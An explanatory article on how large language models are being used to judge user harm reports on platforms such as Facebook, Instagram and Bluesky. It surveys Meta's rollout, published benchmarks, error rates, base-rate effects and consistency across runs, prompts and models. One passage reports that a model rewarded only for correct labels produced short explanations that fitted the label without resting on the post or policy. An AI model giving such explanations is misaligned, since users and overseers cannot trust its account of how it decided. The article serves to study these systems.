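# Using Language Models as First-Line Adjudicators of Harm Reports

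## What happens when a language model is the first to read a harm report?

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what its users publish. Much of it starts with a harm report, a notice from a user or an organisation that a post or account breaks the rules or the law. A first-line adjudicator then makes the first decision on the report, before any appeal. For most of the history of social media, first-line adjudicators were human reviewers, many of whom worked for outside contractors, and classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise particular kinds of violation.

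Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now taking over part of that job. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and other technology companies as "actively moving toward" using LLMs this way. The Board, which Meta founded to review its moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system.

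### From filing to outcome

CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, gave the Oversight Board an example of how much can depend on one symbol. An Instagram post contained an AI-generated video of Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, under the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji. The emoji is a coded reference to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Suppose a user reports this post.

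A user filing a report picks a category, such as hate speech, and may add a few words. Facebook users can also report through a chatbot. In March, Meta (2026) announced a support assistant that takes reports of scams, impersonation and problematic content, and helps people understand why their post was removed and how to appeal. Public authorities report content too. When an authority in an EU member state orders Facebook to act on a post as illegal, Meta first checks the post against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them (Meta, 2025). Only a post that passes this check goes on to a further review.

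A widely seen post may attract hundreds of reports. Platforms generally merge these into one case so that they don't review the same post hundreds of times or give contradictory answers. The case then goes through triage, which sets its place in the queue based on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A suicide threat, for example, should be reviewed before a spam complaint.

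*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes a template of what the model reads, used in experiments at Meta. It contains an instruction, the policy and the post, along with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning as it works through the policy step by step, then returns an answer for each rule and for the case as a whole. The software also extracts a probability *p* that the post breaks the policy. If *p* reaches a threshold τ, which engineers set beforehand using test cases, the post counts as a violation. With τ at 0.8, a post scoring 0.83 counts as a violation and one scoring 0.77 does not. Raising τ means fewer posts are wrongly flagged but more violations are missed, so choosing it is a policy decision as much as a technical one. These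 were training experiments on data from Meta's platforms, and the live system may differ in its details.

After the verdict, the platform may remove the post, reduce its visibility, issue a warning, disable the account, or do nothing. It then notifies the person who posted, and often the person who reported. Language models make it easy to attach a written explanation to each notice, and the Oversight Board hopes that better explanations will be one of their benefits. But when Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right final label, its explanations shrank during training from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and they tended to fit the label without being based on the post or the policy. The team found ways to counter this, such as scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. Even so, a fluent notice is weak evidence of how the system reached its decision.

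The last step is the appeal, which EU law requires large platforms to offer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision when a user appeals the disabling of an account. It confirms that users can still appeal the removal of a single post, but is less specific about who will decide those appeals.

### A policy given as text

Older classifiers learn a platform's rules only from labeled examples, without using the written policy. People label thousands of posts as violating or harmless, and training adjusts the program until its scores match the labels. If the platform changes a rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the program. In their survey of the field, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) describe this process as slow and expensive, and add that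 such classifiers often miss sarcasm, cultural context and coded insults.

With a language model, the platform can put its written policy in the prompt, so an edit takes effect with the next decision. For example, a developer gives OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard a policy, and the model returns a label with an explanation. What counts as "the policy" varies, though. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) separates the labels that name each violation, the rationale behind the rules, and the detailed instructions for enforcing them. Using posts from the social network Bluesky, it compares models that work from these texts with models that work from examples.

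Supplying the full policy did not close the performance gap in that study, which the paper attributes to a lack of "steerability". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that rules in a prompt cannot fully govern a model's behaviour. A paragraph of policy may not override habits from the model's earlier training. A platform that rewrites a rule has good reason to test whether the model's decisions also changed.

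People still label examples to train these models. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. With this method, a few hundred expert-labelled cases often gave results as good as ordinary training on tens of thousands. At Meta, policy staff label the first examples themselves and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of those labels need several rounds of correction. A deployed system may therefore combine a written policy with a good deal of learning from past human judgements.

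Classifiers and language models also differ in what they can take into account. A typical classifier scores one item, such as a comment or an image. Engineers can add account data, but the classifier can use only the kinds of signal its training covered. A language model can consider the post, the biography and recent posts together, and draw on general knowledge from its training, which may include the second meaning of a juice box. But its information about the case is limited to what the platform puts in the prompt. Two friends jokingly trading insults look much like a stranger harassing someone if the prompt leaves out their earlier conversation.

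### Finding, ranking and deciding

Public statistics on automated moderation often combine three jobs. Finding means searching everything users publish, without waiting for a report. Ranking means putting reports in order. Deciding means choosing whether the reported post stays up.

Most of the impressive numbers concern finding harmful content before users report it. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. These figures don't measure how well Meta handles the reports it does receive. Finding harmful content also favours different technology from handling reports. Kath and colleagues note that running a large model over every post is often too slow and costly for a big platform, so smaller models check posts first and escalate the ambiguous ones. There are far fewer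 reports than posts, and a user has already singled out the post in each report.

A system meant to rank reports can begin deciding them without anyone noticing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) disclosed that the company was using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. Meta presented this as a way to give reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to break the rules. But if someone had reported one of the removed posts, taking it out of the queue amounts to rejecting the report without human review. The same document announced that Meta would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. Wrongly rejecting a report of one of those violations matters more than it used to, because an automated search is less likely to catch the post later.

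### Counting the mistakes

An adjudicator makes a false positive when it judges that harmless content or an innocent account breaks the rules, and a false negative when it judges that rule-breaking content is acceptable. A model can be prone to one error and not the other. Kath and colleagues cite experiments in which two older instruction-trained models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, labelled too little content as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which had gone through safety training, labelled too much.

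How much harm a given error rate does depends on the base rate, which is the share of reviewed cases that break the rules. Suppose 10,000 posts are reported, 10% of them break the rules, and a model is right 90% of the time both on posts that break the rules and on posts that don't. It removes 900 of the 1,000 posts that break the rules and 900 of the 9,000 that don't. Half of the posts it removes therefore broke no rule, even though the model is right in 90% of cases.

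The same model gives very different results when the mix of reports changes:

| Base rate among 10,000 reports | Guilty posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 10% |

A model's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts does not necessarily carry over to a queue in which most reports are unfounded.

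The denominator matters just as much when platforms publish their own error rates. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the posts the company removed that quarter were removed by mistake, and wrongful removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts are harmless and nobody tries to remove them. The first is more informative for a person whose post was just removed. Neither figure includes reports that Meta wrongly rejected, and both combine enforcement by classifiers, language models and human reviewers.

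Researchers often also use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a random violating item a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. But the number of innocent posts a platform will remove depends on both, so AUROC can't show that number. The platform still has to choose a threshold to turn scores into decisions.

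All of these measures assume that someone knows the right answer, but trained people often disagree about it. In one dataset of mostly implicitly toxic statements, discussed by Kath and colleagues, human annotators reached only moderate agreement on whether a statement was harmful. In another study, the number of messages people marked as harmful varied systematically with their psychological traits. Liu and colleagues observe that a compiler can reject faulty code, but moderation has no equivalent "safety compiler".

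Meta's estimate of how common nudity and sexual activity are on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributed the rise to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. If that is right, the estimate may have risen by about half while the content stayed much the same. "Accuracy" in this field means agreement with a chosen set of human judgements, usually those of a platform's most experienced reviewers, so an accuracy figure depends on whose judgements were used.

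### How far the practice has gone

Meta is the best-documented case. In May 2025 it said it was testing language models and already using them to clear review queues. By December 2025 it was planning a transition "over the next few years" that would include less human involvement in reviewing reports. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Meta's announcement used only the term "advanced AI", but Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as built on large language models, and named Accenture as one of the firms whose staff had done manual review. Meta said a system would take over only after consistently outperforming existing methods in tests.

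On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wanted to replace more by the end of the year, possibly above 90% for some types of content. Secondary accounts disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. Two articles published on the day of the report, Тунік-Фриз's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* in Ukrainian and 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) in Chinese, date it to "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely because it fits Meta's own chronology, in which the advanced systems were still in testing in December 2025 and deployment was only beginning in March 2026.

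A request for human review can concern an advertisement as well as a post, and an automated system can raise one without any user complaint. So "half of human review requests" does not mean half of all harm reports, and Meta has not published the equivalent figure for harm reports.

heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports, again citing the Financial Times, that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Training had drawn partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. Switching models can change decisions even if the policy stays the same, so test results for one model are only a rough guide to how its successor will perform.

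Meta says its tests favour the models over human reviewers, a claim the next section examines, but some employees are less confident. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that oversight was too thin for such a rapid rollout. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarised Guardian interviews in which staff described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size, and said that users now found wrongful removals harder to fix. Meta disputed this account. Anonymous employees can describe failures they have seen but not how often those failures happen, and Meta has not released the data that would show this. Within days of the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs had already urged Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues,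 *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

Evidence from other platforms is much thinner. Liu and colleagues name Google Ads as another industrial adopter, but its system reviews ads rather than users' reports. The Bluesky study tested models on that network's posts and does not show that Bluesky uses one to review reports. gpt-oss-safeguard makes the method available to small platforms and volunteer-run communities, but *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* found in July 2026 that few had deployed such models to work independently, citing cost, bias and weaker performance outside English.

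## How accurate are language models at judging reported content?

Meta tests its models on content from its own platforms, so its figures come closer than most to measuring real first-line decisions, although it publishes only its main results. Outside researchers publish their data and methods, but they mostly test models on posts that nobody reported.

### Meta's own figures

Meta told the Guardian in November 2026, as Dupré reports, that on average its advanced AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and find 10% more real violations. In March, Meta had said that its systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credited AI with an 80% fall in user reports of accounts impersonating public figures, but that fall doesn't measure how often the system judges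 a report correctly.

Before deployment, Meta compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It has not said how many cases the tests covered or how it chose them. The cases could be reported posts, random posts, or posts that an older classifier had already flagged, and these differ greatly in difficulty. Meta hasn't defined a "mistake" either, though its wording suggests wrongful removals. If ten in every hundred removals by human reviewers are wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would leave about nine, a modest improvement.

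Results by language and policy are also missing, so an average improvement could hide worse results for some languages or policies. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 of them in widely used languages and 100 in smaller ones. A model that makes 700 mistakes in the widely used languages and 170 in the smaller ones makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more in the smaller languages. Meta reported that mistakes fell by over 60% for adult solicitation but by only 13% on average, so some other policies probably improved by less than 13% or got worse. This is likely but not certain, because the tests took place months apart and may have covered different systems.

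The Meta employees the Guardian interviewed that month were much less positive. They said the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. One called the situation "really a mess". Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures, pointed out that users can appeal, and denied that it enforces its rules according to people's politics. Both accounts can be true, because an average also includes the many easy cases that nobody complains about.

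### Models against human reviewers

Researchers usually describe the performance of a human or machine moderator by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the moderator flags. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low.

The most detailed comparison of models with professional reviewers is *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), from the advertising-technology company Zefr. It used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages. The reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and decided whether it belonged to a category that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or children's content. Six models received the title, a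 transcript and either the video or still frames from it, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
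| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

The cheapest models cost about a fortieth as much as human reviewers but made many more errors. About 16% of the videos that Gemini-2.0-Flash flagged were harmless, compared with 2% of those the human reviewers flagged. GPT-4o made fewer of these errors but missed more than a third of the videos showing death, injury or conflict.

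The human score probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because the correct answers came from the same reviewers, with a senior colleague checking a sample of their work. When the reviewers and the colleague made the same mistake, the reviewers' answer counted as correct and a model that gave the right answer was marked wrong. The task also differs from judging a harm report, since a beer advertisement can put off some advertisers without breaking any platform's rules. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may have closed some of the gap.

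Newer models did better on text. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The posts came from Bluesky, which makes its moderation labels public. Two of the researchers judged 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 that it had not labelled. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's decisions 84–91% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 83–92% of the time, so a model was about as close to Bluesky's moderators as another person would be.

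For intolerance and threats, the models almost never flagged a harmless post, but most of them missed considerably more violations than they had for rudeness. In the test of threats, filters run by Microsoft's cloud service blocked between 255 and 324 posts before GPT-5, GPT-4o or Grok 4 could answer. Chou and colleagues counted each block as a decision to flag the post, so these three models' scores for threats partly measure Microsoft's filters.

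### Cheaper decision models

Structured decision models are one attempt to reduce cost, which matters for a platform that handles millions of reports. Like a chatbot, they accept a question or a policy in ordinary language, but they choose from a fixed list of answers and give each a score instead of writing text. Two benchmarks from October 2026 test them on moderation, and both include Jev, a commercial model, and Laya, an open one.

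*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared six decision-model set-ups with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol on four English hate-speech datasets. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Texts | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written to test specific skills (HateCheck) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
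| Texts written to fool classifiers (Dynamic) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Posts from Twitter and Gab (HateXplain) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter (MHS) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Jev scored close to the larger models and cost much less. Judging 1,000 HateCheck texts cost about 3 cents with Jev, 12 cents with Luna and $1.18 with Sol. No model scored highest on every dataset. A small decision model called Decider beat all three on the MHS comments with 0.80, but scored only 0.59 on the texts written to fool classifiers. All three models in the table did best on sentences researchers had written and worst on real posts. A platform choosing a model from a published ranking could easily pick the wrong one for its own users.

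The same experiments tested whether a written definition of hate speech helps. Adding one changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. Across 28 comparisons, agreement with the dataset's labels clearly rose in eight, clearly fell in eight and showed no clear change in the other 12. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the Bluesky study, reported better results with detailed rules, which roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detailed rules may have worked better because they spelled out exceptions, while a short definition leaves the hard cases open.

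### Which violations models recognise

Models are best at detecting explicit violations. In the Bluesky study, four models found 96–98% of the violations among posts that the network's moderation service had already labelled, many of them for pornography, nudity or graphic images.

Distinguishing hateful language from merely offensive language is harder. On the Twitter and Gab posts, Luna found 94% of the hateful ones, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol found 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. When Sol could also answer "offensive", it still labelled 42% of the offensive posts hateful. Paschalides and colleagues also found that decision models identify the targeted group far better than the type of abuse. This is a problem for triage because a threat needs a faster response than an insult.

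Counter-speech is speech that answers hate, often by quoting it. The HateCheck dataset includes counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, and the best models score very well on it overall. But its sentences are short and mostly make their purpose clear. A user who reposts a slur with a weary emoji gives a model much less evidence of their purpose. None of these comparisons includes a separate score for satire, so there is little basis for saying how well models recognise it.

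A model may miss the hidden meaning of coded language, such as the juice-box emoji, or find a hidden meaning that isn't there. In the Zefr study, two models mistook a video titled "grass dealer" for drug content, although the dealer ran a lawn-care company. The Gemini models labelled adult content about sex toys as children's content, probably because of the word "toys". All six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Background knowledge sometimes helped, though. Every model correctly flagged a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, that a human reviewer had passed. Meta says its new systems recognise regional code words, slang and emoji meanings, but it has not published an error rate for them.

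Models are even less accurate at applying rules specific to one community. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used 2,829 pairs of Reddit comments. Each pair came from the same discussion, and only one of the two comments broke a community rule. A model had to name the broken rule or correctly answer that there was none, so answering "no rules broken" every time would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 54–55% when it saw only the comment and 58% at best with the surrounding context. With the comment alone, it named the right rule for about 41% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 31% of the comments that broke no rule.

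GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result fits earlier work. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that instruction-following models struggled with community rules beyond universal ones, such as bans on incivility and hate speech. Chou and colleagues describe an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 caught only 43% of rule-breaking Reddit posts.

Showing a model past decisions seems to help more than giving it the rules alone. In six large Reddit communities, Jev's score rose from 53% to 65% when the prompt included five similar comments and the decisions made on them. Human moderators learn these precedents through experience, and many never appear in the written rules.

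Models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev sentences labelled under 41 categories of Facebook's hate-speech policy. When given the full policy and some past decisions, it recognised 97% of the violating sentences but named the right category for only 54% of them. Someone who receives a notice citing the wrong rule will struggle to write a useful appeal.

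Other cases depend on facts that aren't in the reported content. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication, and an accusation doesn't show whether it is true. The Bluesky researchers say their test lacked conversation threads for judging bullying, outside sources for fact-checking and platform-wide activity for detecting spam. By contrast, Meta describes a system that caught a fake shop from a real brand's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address, all of which were on the page.

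### From benchmark to report queue

The Bluesky study also shows most clearly how much a score depends on which posts a model sees. It tested the same models on random posts, on unlabelled posts that resembled moderated ones, and on posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled. Each cell below lists GPT-5.6 first and Gemini 3.5 second. The last column is calculated from the others.

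| Posts | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 4% / 2% |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 18% / 12% |
| Already labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 75% / 68% |

As expected, precision rises with the base rate. More than two-thirds of GPT-5.6's flags on random posts were wrong, compared with 13% of its flags on posts that Bluesky had already labelled.

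The last column moves in the opposite direction. Both models flagged very few harmless posts in the random sample, but most of the harmless posts in the already-labelled group. Their error rates therefore changed with the mix of posts, although simple base-rate calculations assume that they stay the same. Harmless posts that reach a moderator tend to look like violations, while ordinary ones are easy to recognise because they are about topics such as breakfast or football.

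Users also select which posts get reported, so a platform that measured its false positives on ordinary traffic could badly underestimate how many innocent people it will punish after a report. The platform and people's reasons for reporting determine which row a real queue most resembles. A queue with many spiteful or careless reports would look more like the first row, while one with many sincere reports of borderline posts would look more like the second. The first row's precision and recall are rough because they rest on only about 27 violating posts.

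The high figure in the last row may partly reflect disagreement between people. Bluesky had labelled every post in that group, and the "harmless" ones are those where the researchers, who are not professional moderators, disagreed with the label. The models' judgments matched Bluesky's on most of these posts, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible.

When two models disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers judged which decision was better. They agreed in only 40% of cases. If reports concentrate on posts this hard to judge, a benchmark made up mostly of clear cases will overstate a model's accuracy in practice.

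Most benchmarks also leave out the surrounding conversation. Chou and colleagues excluded replies, and the Bluesky study judged each post on its own. Reports of harassment often concern a series of individually mild messages, so these benchmarks provide little evidence of how well models judge such cases. Supplying the thread may not be enough, though, since GPT-5.2 gained less than three percentage points from the extra context on Reddit.

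The test data may also have been part of a model's training data. Public hate-speech datasets are published with their labels, and AI companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Paschalides and colleagues could not establish whether the models they tested had been trained on the test data. If they had, some of the high scores would reflect memorization. Recent reports that have never been public make a safer test, but generally only platforms have them.

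On random Bluesky posts, the network's own moderation service flagged no innocent posts but caught only 12% of the violations, while Gemini 3.5 caught 67%. A platform that replaces such a service with a language model would probably remove far more harmful posts, but also more innocent ones.

### Tips sent to the police

Some decisions lead to a report outside the platform. US federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material. Investigators have complained about the quality of these reports, and their evidence comes largely from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. According to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026), members of the Internet Crimes Against Children taskforce, which the US Justice Department supports, say Meta's automated tools flood them with "junk" tips. One New Mexico agent testified that tips to his department from Meta doubled between 2024 and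 2025. Many lacked the images, videos or text needed to investigate.

According to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*, investigators say that conversations between adolescents make up a sizeable part of Meta's alerts. Officers must still review each tip by hand, which leaves less time for children in real danger. New Mexico officials had described many of the tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, attributed the volume to federal reporting law when he testified in March (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*).

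Both explanations may be partly right. A company that faces legal consequences for failing to report abuse has good reason to set a low threshold for reporting and accept more false positives. A tip sent without its image is a different kind of failure, because the system may have judged the content correctly but given the police too little to act on.

The testimony doesn't establish an error rate for language models because it doesn't separate their tips from those of older detection tools. The agents also testified in a case their own state had brought against Meta. That case ended with penalties and remedies worth $942 million, but the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) bases the state's claims on product design and deceptive statements, not on the quality of tips. A useful measure would be the share of tips that investigators could act on, reported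 separately for each detection method and for tips a person checked before Meta sent them.

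## Does the same case get the same decision?

Accuracy is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show whether two people who post the same joke get the same decision, or whether the decision would have been different an hour later.

A model's answer to the same report can change for at least four reasons. Its output is partly random, so a second run may give a different answer. Someone may reword the prompt. The model's supplier may update it. The platform may also switch to another model while keeping the same policy. Researchers have tested each of these, though often on tasks that only resemble handling harm reports.

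### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers who keep almost every post will usually agree, even if they choose which posts to remove at random. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If A is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each removes posts, then kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C). A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

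Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 posts and each removes 30. They remove 20 of the same posts and keep 60 of the same posts, so they agree on 80%. If each had picked 30 posts at random, they would both have removed about 9 (0.3 × 0.3) and both kept about 49 (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Kappa can look surprisingly low when violations are rare. Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The second column below shows a queue in which each reviewer removes only four posts.

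| | Mixed queue | Mostly harmless queue |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 20 | 2 |
| Both keep | 60 | 94 |
| They disagree | 20 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| AC1 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The same decisions can produce a mediocre kappa and an excellent AC1, so either score is a poor guide to the other.

### Repeated runs

Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested small open models at this setting on content from seven safety benchmarks, asking only whether to flag each item. The models' rates of false alarms and misses varied little across three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

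Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models judged the quality of answers rather than moderating posts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the verdict flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely causes are tiny rounding differences and the way servers batch requests, and a platform using someone else's model can't control either.

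The wording of an answer varies more than the verdict. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs at temperature 0 for only 73% of prompts. A platform that removes identical posts from two users could therefore give them different explanations.

A model's decision changes between runs mostly in borderline cases. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of a few Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. If decisions on reported posts vary in the same way, a model will judge obvious violations consistently, but its decision on a borderline post will depend partly on luck. Each further report that triggers a new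 review would then be another chance for the post to be removed.

### Rewording the prompt

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reviews research that found even capitalisation, punctuation and the order of examples can affect how well a model classifies text. Larger edits can matter more. As the previous section described, adding a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of one model's decisions.

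The Bluesky study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found much more stability. It gave each model four versions of the network's policy, from a bare list of labels to the full text. Google's Gemma 4 made the same decision about whether to flag a random post under all four versions 95% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did so 96% of the time. But nearly all random posts are harmless and easy to recognise as such. Gemma's decision changed on about 50 posts in 1,000, slightly more than the total it flagged with the full policy. Some of those changes were improvements.

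An edit can also fail to change the decisions it was meant to affect. Chance and Chang tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. Explaining the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use to the models changed their justifications more than their decisions. A platform that checked a few explanations after such an edit could easily conclude that the new rule was working.

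Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, assigned the model different personalities while keeping the rules the same. They used the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by traits such as introversion and extraversion. Each prompt named a type, described it and asked whether a text was hate speech. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0.

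Giving a model a different personality can change its decisions on the same cases. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on about 20,600 tweets that people had labelled either hateful or merely offensive. It gave different answers for 63% of them when its personality type changed from ENFP to ESFP, which differ in a single trait, but for only 8% when comparing INTJ with ISTJ. The first gap was so large because the model's internal scores favoured "yes" for every tweet under ESFP, so it no longer distinguished hateful tweets from offensive ones.

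People's judgments also vary with personality, but the models' personas didn't reproduce the pattern. Yuan and colleagues asked 293 students and staff to label 20 of the texts. ESFPs called 67.5% of them hateful, and three other types called fewer than half hateful. People whose type includes "feeling" tended to label more texts hateful, whereas in the models the "thinking" and "judging" traits raised confidence in a hateful label.

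Prompts often assign the model a role, even if platforms are unlikely to assign it a Myers-Briggs type. The prompt in the Bluesky study, for example, begins by describing the model as "an expert content moderator". The persona results are a good reason to test such a line before changing it, although the models were small and the texts were hard to classify.

### Different models, one policy

Models with no shared policy can score the same content very differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, which are services that score text for categories such as hate and violence. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's endpoint gave an average score of 0.94 and OpenAI's gave 0.42.

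Two systems can score the same text differently and still reach the same decision, because each has its own threshold. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag text scoring about 0.40 or higher, and Mistral's about 0.63 or higher. But some gaps were too wide for thresholds to explain. Friendly sentences about members of the alt-right averaged 0.96 with Mistral's endpoint and 0.00 with GPT-4o. Mistral's system seemed to react to the mention of the group, while GPT-4o seemed to react to what the sentence said about it. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the systems no definition of hate speech, so their results show the systems' default standards, not how they would apply a platform's rules.

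The Bluesky study did supply the rules. Each model read the full policy of about 3,000 words, which the researchers divided into 177 rules, and chose one label for each post. The test used 4,000 posts in four groups of 1,000. Models agreed least on the group that Bluesky had already labelled, so the researchers examined it most closely. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached an AC1 of 0.78 on that group and scored higher on the other three.

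Many of the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring labels. For example, Qwen often labelled an image pornographic when Gemma labelled it sexually suggestive. Other disagreements were over whether a post was acceptable at all, and these mostly concerned rudeness.

Each model then had to explain its decision and quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Gemma never cited about half of the 177 rules, and neither model cited 40% of them. When the rules were ranked by how often each model cited them, the correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order) was 0.82 when the models agreed on a label and 0.58 when they disagreed. For Gemma and Gemini 3.5, it fell further, from 0.87 to 0.48. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about rudeness, Gemma tended to cite the definition of a rude post, while Qwen cited the exceptions for strong language that doesn't attack anyone.

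The study presents this as evidence that the models interpret the policy differently. That may be right, but part of the effect is automatic, because the models quoted the policy after deciding, and a model that has just labelled a post rude will naturally quote the rule on rudeness. The citations show where two readings of the policy differ, but they don't establish that the readings caused the decisions.

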